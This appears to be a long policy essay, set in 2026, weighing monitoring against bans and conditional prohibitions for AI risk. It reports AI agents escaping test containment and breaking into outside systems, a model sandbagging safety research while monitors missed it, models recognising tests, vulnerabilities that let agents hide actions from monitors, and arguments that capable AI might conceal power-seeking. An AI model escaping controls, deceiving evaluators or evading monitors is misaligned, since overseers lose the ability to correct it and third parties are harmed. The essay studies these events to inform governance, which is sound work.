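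The warning also did not help UK AISI, which could have used it. The institute's agents began misbehaving on 25 July, four days after OpenAI's announcement. Mythos 5 took most of the unauthorised actions. The same model had been involved in one of the incidents that Anthropic had found the day before and not yet made public. UK AISI says that it had accepted the risk of giving earlier models internet access and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced. A human reviewer eventually rejected the malicious code. The institute says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

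On balance, the incidents support monitoring more as a way to learn than as a way to prevent harm. Once someone looked, they found plenty of evidence, and the lessons spread quickly. But in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases, the people who could stop the agents did so only after the agents had broken into someone else's systems. Those delays were tolerable because the agents were trying to cheat on a test. The same delays would have been far too long if the agents had been trying to do something irreversible.

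### What silence proves

In July, KQED noted that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed that their models had escaped containment. It warned that Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Mistral and Chinese developers might have had incidents they had not disclosed. On 6 August, the news outlet The Information reported that a Meta model had attacked an outside service during a test, and Meta then confirmed it to Fortune (2026). Meta said it was investigating, according to CTV News.

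Irregular, the outside company running Meta's test, had also worked on the tests in which Anthropic's incidents occurred. Anthropic told Irregular about those incidents on 27 July. If a public body had received the same report, officials could have asked Irregular that day which other developers it worked for and whether their models had done anything similar. Instead, the public learned about the Meta incident ten days later from a journalist's sources.

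A developer may be silent because nothing happened, because it has not looked, or because it looked and prefers not to say. Even the developer can find it hard to tell the first two apart, as Anthropic's missed records show. METR (2026) reported at the end of August that an initial scan of its own tests had found no agents hacking third parties. That is better evidence of no incidents than silence from a larger company, although an initial scan can miss things.

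Companies also have no agreed rule about what to disclose. OpenAI told ITPro that the AI community lacks a clear standard for reporting misaligned behaviour in training and testing, and said it was developing one. Until then, each company decides which events are serious enough to mention. OpenAI let METR publish nearly everything important to its conclusions about the Hugging Face incident. Anthropic was less open in a separate METR review of how far AI was speeding up its research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the reviewers found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. That commercial reason is understandable, but a regulator relying on voluntary disclosure would have the same trouble seeing the evidence.

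## Would warning signs be noticed in time?

The argument that monitoring can prevent a catastrophe depends on five premises:

1. Catastrophes have precursors.
2. Someone can observe the precursors.
3. The observers report them to people who could act.
4. Those people understand what the reports mean.
5. They can act before the response window closes.

OpenAI's alarm of June 2026 failed at the fourth premise, because staff saw the warning and passed it on but nobody understood what it meant. If a catastrophe does have a precursor, and each of the four later steps succeeds 80 per cent of the time, the probability that the precursor leads to action in time is 0.8^4, or about 41 per cent. Monitoring can do better if a catastrophe has many precursors, because acting on one of them in time may be enough.

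### Do catastrophes have precursors?

Disasters in aviation and nuclear power often followed smaller failures of the same kind. When a system has several safeguards, one or two usually fail many times before all of them fail at once. AI has fit this pattern so far, since agents broke out of tests before any was known to have caused mass harm.

However, hindsight exaggerates the pattern. An investigator who works backwards from a crash will nearly always find something that looks like a warning, and may overlook hundreds of similar events that did not lead to a crash.

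Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, expects fewer visible warnings as AI systems become better at strategy, whether or not anyone has made them safer. A system that understands its situation may wait to seek power until it expects to succeed. A drop in incidents could therefore mean that models had become safer or that they had become more careful about when to act.

Defenders of monitoring can answer that the first model to try something dangerous will probably do it badly. The agents of 2026 left messages on public websites and tripped alarms. If abilities rise gradually, models should be clumsy before they are competent, but when progress is fast the clumsy stage may last only months. Carlsmith argues that early warnings are more useful than late ones because weaker systems are easier to control and researchers have more time to learn from them.

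### Can anyone observe them?

AI developers can record nearly everything a model does on their own computers and use AI to read the records. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an automated review of GPT-5's written reasoning caught many cases of cheating. It also helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose.

Evaluators worry that a model could hide an ability and get the same score as a model that lacks it. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) cites experiments from 2024 in which models did worse on tests they recognised. By 2026 developers were finding similar behaviour in their newest models. In November OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had done worse work on some safety research without saying so, and that the company's monitors had mostly missed it. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed more signs of recognising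 tests.

OpenAI eventually found the problem after staff noticed odd behaviour and researchers compared how the model handled similar tasks with different stated purposes. A good experiment can therefore catch what routine monitoring misses, but only if someone first suspects that something is wrong.

Even an honest test can become too easy for newer models. In May 2026 METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure abilities beyond a certain level, and in November it published an update with much longer tasks. Testers also cannot see what people do with downloaded models, because no developer holds records of that use.

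### Do the observers report them?

In May and August 2026, an Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed. Anthropic itself told the government and disclosed the incident publicly in October, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026).

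The disclosure prompted a government response within days. A new White House task force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and put a senior defence official in charge of designing a way to report them. Three federal agencies published voluntary advice on preparing for incidents during training. A supporter of monitoring would point out that a harmless mistake had led the government to start building a reporting channel.

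At the end of November, though, *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) still described companies as deciding how, when and what to report. Nobody knows what share of incidents they disclose. To estimate it, researchers would have to find incidents independently and check how many the companies had reported, as researchers did for the side effects of medicines. The share could well be higher for AI than for medicines, because a few large developers can assign staff to reporting, whereas busy doctors have little time for it. But developers also have more to lose from reporting an incident, which could lower the share.

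### Do the recipients understand them?

Staff can miss serious warning signs among false alarms. Suppose a company monitors 10 million sessions, 10 of which are dangerous. If its monitor flags every dangerous session and 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones, staff receive about 10,010 alerts, of which about one in a thousand is real. Sidhu and colleagues warn that the burden of checking alerts may grow as AI systems and their monitors multiply.

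Experts can also disagree after studying the same evidence closely. METR had far more access than most regulators get when it assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Even so, much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained quite uncertain how to combine it. Evidence about catastrophic risks is even harder to interpret because, as the World Internet Conference acknowledges, researchers do not yet understand well what conditions could trigger a catastrophe.

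Officials may not need to fully understand a warning sign before acting on it, just as people leave a building when the fire alarm sounds without first finding out what is burning. Mehta proposes that a government clearinghouse send each report to a group of specialists in that kind of threat, who would follow a plan written beforehand. OpenAI's new rule of pausing after 30 minutes of doubt also allows people to act before they fully understand the problem.

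The difficulty is agreeing on what counts as a warning sign. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) notes that developers publish quite different thresholds and that nobody has a reliable way to confirm whether a model has crossed one. Disagreement about this can block a joint response. A simple rule for when to pause also causes unnecessary stoppages, and a company that has paused several times for no good reason will want to relax the rule.

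### Can they act before the window closes?

The last premise is a condition on time:

detection + reporting + analysis + decision + implementation < response window

Suppose a developer takes 10 days to discover that its model has copied itself to an outside server and another 15 days to report it, which is California's limit. Officials then need 30 days to analyse the report and 14 to decide what to do, and the company needs 6 to carry out their order. If the copy could do serious harm after 60 days, the order takes effect too late, on day 75, even though nobody missed a deadline. New York's three-day reporting deadline would shorten the total to 63 days, which is still too long. Reporting laws usually limit only the time a developer takes to report, and in this example the officials' analysis takes longer.

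AI models also keep changing while officials work. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate for METR that models' "time horizon", a measure of how long a task they can complete, doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the time horizon of the best models grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/3.6) during a delay of *t* months.

| Delay | An example of such a delay | Growth in time horizon |
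|---|---|---|
| **15 days** | California's reporting deadline | 1.1 times |
| **3 months** | Anthropic's detection lag for its April incidents | 1.8 times |
| **11 months** | From the Grok scandal to the EU's new bans | 8 times |
| **12 months** | Typical gap between versions of Japan's business guidelines | 10 times |
| **15 months** | From Japan's AI law taking full effect to its draft amendment | 18 times |

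After a three-month delay, officials are therefore responding to a model whose successors can handle tasks almost twice as long. After a year, the successors can handle tasks about ten times as long. The safeguards officials order may suit the old model better than the new one.

The time available to notice warning signs may be shrinking further. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic have lately advanced about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. If the doubling time halved to 1.8 months, a year's delay would mean growth of about 100 times instead of ten.

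Some responses are still fast enough. For example, a company can switch off a model on its own computers within minutes. But *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) notes that legal, institutional and physical safeguards can take years to establish, so governments that start only after a capability has arrived will finish too late. Settling a regulator's powers and plans in advance speeds up its decision but doesn't shorten the time needed to build a vaccine factory or hire inspectors.

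### What a time horizon measures

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes successfully half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR tests models on a large set of tasks and estimates how long each would take a human expert, mostly by paying people to attempt them. It then fits a curve to show how a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent.

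In March 2025 the best models had a time horizon of about an hour, measured by how long tasks take people. By November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on METR's newer tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that models typically finish tasks several times faster than people, so a 27-hour horizon does not mean that a model works alone for 27 hours.

The growth rate seems more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated both to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time moved by less than 10 per cent in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In the January 2026 version of METR's task set, only 5 of the 31 longest tasks had measured human times (METR, 2026). METR reported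 a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025 from its original task set, but cautioned that the trend was somewhat sensitive to the choice of tasks.

Equal multiples of task length may also represent unequal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

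A more basic objection is that the tasks are unlike real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) used data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that horizons on real research tasks were far shorter and growing more slowly. At an 80 per cent success rate, projections based on METR's measurements were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. METR also finds models weaker where success is hard to check. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which relays *MIT Technology Review*, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and judged none of the designs useful, although it rates some newer models "borderline above the bar" on such tasks.

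If Naam is right, officials have more time than the table suggests for dangers that depend on messy practical work. They gain less time where the dangerous work resembles METR's tasks, some of which are in cybersecurity.

A time horizon does not measure danger. The tasks cover software, machine learning and cybersecurity, so the result is weak evidence of whether a model could help someone grow a virus. Danger also depends on what a model can access and who is using it. A model with a 27-hour horizon on an isolated computer may be safer than one with a 5-hour horizon and control of a power company's network. One of the method's main authors warned, in an essay for METR (2026), that doubling the horizon does not even double the amount of work that AI can automate. The doubling time is best used as a rough guide to how quickly an official's knowledge of AI goes out of date.

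### The chance of getting no warning at all

In a simple model, the chance that monitors miss every precursor to a catastrophe falls exponentially as the average number of precursors rises. Suppose a catastrophe has *n* precursors on average, occurring independently, and monitors catch each one with probability *p*. The number they catch then follows a Poisson distribution, the usual one for counts of independent events, with an average of *np*, so the chance that they catch none is e^(−*np*).

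In a typical study, 6 per cent of drug reactions reached the authorities. If precursors to an AI catastrophe were reported at the same rate (*p* = 0.06), 10 precursors would produce an expected 0.6 warnings (*np*), and the chance of no warning would be about 55 per cent. With 50 precursors, *np* rises to 3 and the chance falls to about 5 per cent. Raising *p* from 6 to 30 per cent would have the same effect with only 10 precursors. Even poor monitoring can therefore work if there are enough small accidents, but a catastrophe with few precursors needs very good monitoring.

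Only precursors that leave enough time to respond should count. Suppose the response takes 75 days, as in the earlier example, and 40 of the 50 precursors occur in the last two months before the catastrophe. Only 10 then come early enough, and the chance of no useful warning is back to 55 per cent. Rapid progress makes this clustering more likely because it squeezes precursors into a shorter period.

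The assumption that monitors catch each precursor independently is the weakest part of the model. Many precursors could escape for the same reason: the law might not cover them, the only developer that sees them might keep quiet, or a new model might have learned to behave well whenever it detects a monitor. Suppose there is a one in five chance that monitors are blind to a whole type of precursor, and that otherwise they catch each one with probability 7.5 per cent. The average is still 6 per cent. But with 50 precursors, the chance of no warning is now

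0.2 + 0.8 × e^(−3.75) ≈ 22 per cent

instead of 5. With 500 precursors it is still 20 per cent, because more events don't help a monitor that cannot see any of them. To get below 20 per cent, a regulator would need a different source of information, such as whistleblowers or tests by outsiders.

Dependence can also help, because one detected warning sign can lead to the detection of several more. OpenAI's disclosure had this effect at Anthropic, although someone still has to detect the first sign.

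Officials also have to act on a warning in time. In the earlier comparison of a five-year ban with permission, permission was the better choice for an irreversible harm only if monitoring prevented more than 77.5 per cent of disasters. With *np* = 3, officials get at least one warning 95 per cent of the time. If they act in time in four out of five of those cases, they prevent 76 per cent of disasters, slightly below the threshold.

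### Biological attack

Testers can find out that a model gives dangerous advice about biological attacks before anyone uses it. A would-be attacker would still need time to obtain materials and do the laboratory work, which could leave months to respond. But careful trials of this kind can finish after stronger models have arrived, as Anthropic found.

Monitoring looks much weaker once an attacker has begun. A small group may do most of its work in private, and if it runs a downloaded model on its own computer, no company can see what it asks. Failed attempts can also pass unrecognised, even when there is time to act on them. In 1993 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax bacteria from a Tokyo rooftop. The strain was harmless, and neighbours complained only of the smell. The authorities did not learn what the cult had sprayed until after its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in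 1995, nearly two years later.

If the first clear sign is a patient, the time to respond may already be running out. Suppose an engineered disease doubles its cases every five days and doctors need 20 days to realise what is happening. By then there are 16 times as many cases as at the start. There are also likely to be few observable precursors, and the warning model gives its worst results when there are few.

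### Cyberattack

Cyberattacks satisfy the early premises much better. Minor attacks are common, victims often notice them, and security companies regularly share information about new methods. A defender who repairs a flaw after a small attack may prevent a large one. Many kinds of damage are also reversible, because a company with good backups can restore its data.

The fourth premise is harder to satisfy because small attacks are so common. Thousands of break-ins lead to nothing worse than theft, and an analyst has to recognise the few that are preparation for shutting down a power grid. It may also be unclear who is responsible, as it was when Hugging Face first detected OpenAI's agents.

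A capable attacker can also avoid giving a warning by saving the best methods for the main attack. An AI agent might then need only minutes to move from one system to the next, far less than any government needs to reach a decision. Automatic defences could respond that quickly. The useful time for officials to act is earlier, after a test shows that a model can carry out such an attack and before many people have a model that good.

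### Loss of control

In 2026, the clearest warning signs were of loss of control. Developers are best placed to notice them because they have the records and the technical knowledge, and they also have the power to stop the model.

But AI models may respond to being monitored. If more capable models are better at recognising tests and evading monitors, then *p*, the chance of detecting a given precursor, falls for every precursor at once, just as the stakes rise. The independence assumption is therefore least plausible for this threat, and months without warning signs are weaker evidence of safety than they would be in aviation.

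The time available to respond could also run out suddenly. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* imagines an unreleased model that copies itself to rented cloud computers. The exercise is to establish who would detect this today, which agency would take charge, and what legal powers that agency would need to stop it. A developer can switch off a model in its own data centre, but not copies running on computers rented from another company in another country. California's reporting law, for example, gives no office the power to order a shutdown.

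### Do governments act on warning shots?

In writing on AI risk, a "warning shot" is a limited accident, or a failed attempt at something worse, that alerts people to a greater danger. Some hope that a warning shot will persuade governments to act. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) suggests that rapid progress towards global rules may become politically possible only in a crisis, when the consequences of inaction are too great to ignore.

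Chatham House also observes that such an opportunity closes as attention shifts, established interests recover, or another crisis begins. After a warning shot, a government therefore has to act in time to contain the danger and before the public's attention moves on, and it is more likely to do both if it has a plan ready. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* found that nobody had systematically matched a wide range of AI scenarios to the capabilities needed to respond. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) had listed the basic questions a year earlier, including which events might serve as warning shots and how the world would shut down a capable system that had escaped.

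*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a more pessimistic argument, based on a model of companies racing to build very powerful AI. In a simplified version, a company gains 10 units by leading the race and 1 by following. Whoever leads, each company faces a 10 per cent chance of a disaster in which they all lose *D* units. Leading is therefore worth 10 − 0.1*D* and following is worth 1 − 0.1*D*. The difference is 9 units whatever *D* is, so a warning shot that makes everyone fear the disaster more gives no company a reason to slow down.

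It can even speed up the race. If each company thinks the chance of disaster is 5 per cent when it leads and 10 per cent when a rival does, the advantage of leading becomes 9 + 0.05*D*, where *D* is the harm a disaster would do. Each company therefore has more reason to race when it expects a worse disaster.

The result depends on the disaster being equally likely at any speed. If racing makes companies careless and slowing down makes them safer, *D* no longer cancels out, and fear gives them a reason to slow down. OpenAI's pause in August 2026 fits the simple model badly, though it was short. Even in the model, a warning shot can work if it leads governments to change the payoffs, for instance by making companies liable for harm.

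In response to the incidents of 2026, the European Commission sent formal questions, the White House began designing a reporting process, and Japan outlined binding duties for the most capable systems. None of the three banned a capability. They mostly chose to collect more warnings, which is reasonable only if later warnings also arrive in time.

### Prohibitions and the same clock

A ban that does not yet exist is usually slower than monitoring, because after a warning officials have to draft it, a legislature has to pass it, and someone has to enforce it. Even the EU's ban on sexual deepfakes, which legislators added to an existing bill, took about eleven months. The Commission proposed its first four AI bans in April 2021, and officials did not have the AI Act's powers to investigate violations until August 2026. Governments can act much faster with powers they already hold, as Indonesia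 did when it blocked Grok within days.

A ban already in force protects people before any warning signs appear, so the chance of missing them all matters much less. The American reviewer who held up thalidomide, for example, did not need reports of birth defects, because the company could not sell the drug without approval.

Even under a prohibition, someone has to notice a violation, report it and stop it before it does harm. This is easier than noticing warning signs if the forbidden activity is large and visible, such as building a huge data centre, but just as hard if it is one person using a downloaded model at home.

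A standing ban also goes out of date. If legislators forbid systems above a fixed level of ability and that level becomes ordinary within two years, the ban will cover many products they never meant to stop. If they forbid only the dangerous methods they know about, developers may find others. Revising the ban takes new legislation, and AI keeps improving in the meantime. A ban that takes effect on an agreed trigger avoids the delay of drafting and passing a law in an emergency, but someone still has to notice when the trigger has been met.

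## Banning dangerous capabilities, outright or on a trigger

A government that wants to keep a dangerous AI capability from appearing can ban it outright, require a licence before anyone trains or releases a model that might have it, or write a conditional prohibition that takes effect when a model reaches a capability threshold. The choice matters most while nobody knows how dangerous a new model is. An outright ban stops the developer from building the model, a licensing law makes the developer persuade an official first, and a conditional prohibition lets work continue until someone finds that the model has crossed the threshold.

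### What the proposals say

Two public appeals in 2025 drew wide attention to the idea of outright bans. In one, published in September, more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and AI researchers, asked governments to agree on international "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026. Their examples included giving AI control of nuclear weapons and building systems that copy themselves without human permission. Governments had reached no such agreement by early December 2026.

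In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The signatories would keep the ban until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Even this outright ban could therefore be lifted, but the signatories did not specify who would decide whether a consensus existed.

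Draft treaties are more detailed. In one, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and forbid research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Inspectors would track AI chips and check how their owners use them. Today's safe applications would stay legal.

China comes closest to having a licence in force. Since August 2023, companies there have had to pass a security assessment and register with regulators before offering the public a chatbot that could influence public opinion. But the assessment is mostly about forbidden content, and it applies to release rather than training. In the United States, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill in September 2025 that would ban the release of any model trained with more than 10^26 operations unless its developer took part in a federal testing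 programme.

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed something like a licence for its own training runs. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI admits that such arguments are hard to make rigorous for AI because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. The larger weakness is that OpenAI would both write and accept the safety case for its own runs.

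OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* contains a conditional prohibition. Besides promising to halt development at the Critical threshold, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that reaches the lower High threshold until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. A group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership approves or rejects them. A board committee oversees the decision, and nobody outside the company has a vote.

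On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed an industry-wide version in *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, explains that a company would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold, and that the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rule.

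They leave it to society to decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence. OpenAI had taken a similar position in 2023, when it wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that people around the world should democratically set the bounds for AI. It said it did not yet know how to design a mechanism for this, and it still has not proposed one.

### Why permission might have to come first

The case for all three designs starts from the premises that AI could cause irreversible harm and that a warning may not come in time to prevent it. Advocates conclude that developers should need permission before they take the risk.

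Few people dispute that some of the harms could be irreversible. Bommasani and colleagues, who mostly recommend transparency and monitoring, accept that powerful AI without safeguards could cause "potentially irreversible harms", though they note that experts disagree about how likely these are. There may also be no useful warning, since officials would have to detect it, understand it and act on it while there is still time to respond.

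The conclusion doesn't follow from these premises alone. Nearly every activity has some tiny chance of leading to an irreversible disaster, and nobody wants to require permits for all of them. The argument must also show that the chance is large enough to justify the losses from waiting. It also assumes that the rule will work. If dangerous developers evade a ban, society loses the benefits and suffers the harm anyway.

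Evasion can make a ban worse than monitored permission. In the earlier comparison, which used invented numbers, a five-year ban meant losing 45 units of benefits, while monitored permission had an expected loss of 200 × (1 − *q*), where *q* was the chance that monitoring would prevent the disaster. If a share *e* of disasters happens despite the ban, because someone breaks it or works where it does not apply, the ban's expected loss rises to 45 + 200*e*. This is lower than the loss under permission only if *e* is below 0.775 − *q*. If monitoring would prevent half of all disasters, for example, the ban would have to prevent more than 72.5 per cent of them to be the better choice.

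### Can legislators define and measure the danger?

"Superintelligence" has no agreed boundary, and few capabilities are dangerous in every use. Advocates of bans reply that laws often forbid a measurable proxy for the danger. A speed limit, for example, applies even to drivers who could safely go faster.

Training compute is the usual proxy for an AI model's capabilities. California sets its threshold at 10^26 operations and the EU sets its at 10^25. A developer can calculate compute before training begins, when there is no model to test, so a law that restricts training in advance almost has to use it.

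The compute needed for a given capability keeps falling. If better methods cut it to a third each year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 4 × 10^24 in three years, which is below both thresholds. Legislators could keep lowering the limit, but it would then cover more and more harmless models. Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and recommend that policymakers be able to replace the measure as well as update the number.

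OpenAI's proposed measure is perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the words that actually come next in a passage the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, its perplexity is

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

A model that always gives the correct word a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. Lower scores are better. According to Constantin, OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ", and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has published the company's scores.

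Calculating perplexity takes little compute and doesn't require anyone to guess which dangers to test for. But companies' scores are comparable only if they all use the same text and none has trained on it. Training a model to work as an agent can also make it more dangerous without making it better at predicting ordinary text. OpenAI says that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, and perplexity does not measure that.

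### Would a ban hold?

Training a frontier model takes a great many specialised chips and a lot of electricity, which inspectors can look for. The draft treaty would forbid dangerous research as well as large training runs. Inspectors would probably find the research ban the hardest part to verify, because a better training method may fit in a few pages of notes. The treaty's supporters can reply that a method is of limited use to someone without chips to run it on.

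Another objection is that a ban in one country leaves developers elsewhere free to continue. President Trump made a political version of this argument in September 2026, when he said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was leading China and meant to keep its lead (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). That same week he had agreed with President Xi Jinping to share information on AI dangers. Advocates answer that a treaty led by both countries would weaken the reason to race, and that a small group of governments could control the supply of the most advanced chips because few companies make them. This makes a joint ban more feasible, but both governments would still have to want one.

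A ban on a dangerous capability protects people much less once anyone can download an open-weight model that has it. Advocates see this as a reason to restrict training early. For the same reason, a single developer outside the agreement could defeat the ban by releasing such a model.

A ban also deprives society of the benefits of more capable AI, including some of the knowledge needed to make AI safe. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* argues that developers cannot predict every problem from theory and have to learn through "iterative deployment", releasing systems in stages and studying what happens. Advocates of a ban usually want to keep today's systems and specialised tools, and to forbid only AI that is general, autonomous and smarter than people. That would preserve many benefits, though perhaps not medical cures that only a more general system would find. Their better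 reply is that developers cannot use iterative deployment to learn from a disaster that leaves no chance to try again.

### SB 1047 and the RAISE Act

California came close to adopting a conditional prohibition in 2024. SB 1047 covered models whose training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety plan and make sure it could shut the model down completely. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Developers would have judged that risk themselves, so the bill did not amount to a licensing system. The attorney general could have sued violators.

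Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. His main reason, as quoted by KQED, was that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security". He also said that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that the bill took no account of whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

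His criticism of the threshold was fair, but it supported adding rules for small models more than it supported rejecting the rules for large ones. The law he signed a year later, SB 53, kept the threshold of 10^26 operations and dropped the restriction on release. KQED reports that legislators had softened the bill to overcome industry opposition, which explains the change better than the veto message does.

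New York followed a similar path. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from releasing a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. Governor Hochul signed the act in December after legislators agreed to amend it, and the amended text omits the release restriction. Neither state enforced such a restriction, so there is no evidence of how well one would have worked.

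### Companies' promises to pause

Some companies had voluntarily promised to stop in similar circumstances. The Future of Life Institute rates nine leading AI companies twice a year. According to KQED, its 2026 AI Safety Index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if they approached certain red lines, even while publicly suggesting that they were open to a pause. The institute campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, so it is not neutral, but Anthropic's removal of its pause commitment in February supports the finding. Anthropic replaced the commitment with safety roadmaps and risk reports, as Mehta notes, so it exchanged a conditional prohibition for monitoring.

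Companies may sincerely want a pause but refuse to stop alone. In a July 2026 letter, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to find a way to slow AI down if progress became too rapid. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue*.

The following month, OpenAI announced a pause, while Anthropic said that its most capable models would not need one if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) points out that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public and might now release models on different schedules. Their different positions may have been justified, since their models and safeguards were not the same, but no outside body had the authority to decide.

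### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI's first pause began as an emergency stop immediately after the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, then decided task by task what could resume. It announced its two-week halt in some training on 18 August, after the two weeks had ended.

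During the pause, OpenAI isolated its systems better, tested them against attacks and extended its monitoring. It estimates that monitoring now adds roughly 20 per cent to the computation needed for the work being monitored.

The second pause followed an incident on 20 September, when an agent learning to search the web found a gap in the system that filters website addresses and reached a public chatbot. The agent was supposed to see only a stored copy of the web. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its safety case had assumed the model could not reach the live internet. This is a good argument for safety cases, because OpenAI had written its assumption down and the escape showed at once that the case no longer held. The company stopped the affected run and, within a week, paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for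 its most capable models.

| | First pause, announced in August | Second pause, September–October |
|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | The Hugging Face break-in and evidence about Astra | An agent reached the live internet |
| **What stopped** | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models |
| **Length** | Two weeks, and longer for the largest run | Ended on 1 October, 11 days after the escape |
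| **Before restart** | Stronger isolation, attack tests and wider monitoring | Closing the gap, barring internet access and more attack tests |
| **Who decided** | OpenAI | OpenAI |

When OpenAI announced the second pause, it said it would resume only when it was "confident" in its additional safeguards, which is a subjective standard. In practice it did something more demanding. It set teams of AI agents to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet, and ways for agents to communicate between tasks meant to be isolated.

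Outsiders did not confirm that this was enough. According to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), METR and Redwood Research had separately found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had since fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but neither organisation had verified the fixes.

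OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in September because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, CBS News reported in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. A company can evidently pause even when no law requires it to, and OpenAI told the Associated Press that it expected to do so again. The short pauses may have been long enough, since engineers can close a gap in a filter within days. But they cannot remove a model's tendency to look for gaps that quickly, and a restart test that examines only the filter will not detect that tendency.

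### Adding an independent judge

A conditional prohibition that does not depend on the company's goodwill needs a measurable trigger, a stop that happens by default, an independent judge, and a test to pass before restarting.

OpenAI has built much of the default stop, starting with its 30-minute rule for serious alerts. By November, its systems also stopped a training job automatically if monitors detected a model reaching the internet, and could halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *OpenAI Publishes Three-Stage Safety Measures for AI in Development* (2026). But OpenAI still chooses the triggers, judges the alerts and sets the test for restarting.

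Mehta's *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (July 2026) proposes a way to supply the missing judge. Its design borrows from the bank regulation that followed the 2008 financial crisis and has two layers. The first is the government clearinghouse that passes warnings to groups of specialists. These groups would be independent of the companies whose reports they receive, and a company's own staff would have to step aside when its case came up.

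The second layer ties restrictions to measurements. The main one, effective compute-at-risk, estimates how much damage a misaligned model could do:

*ECAR* = *C* × *A* × *R*

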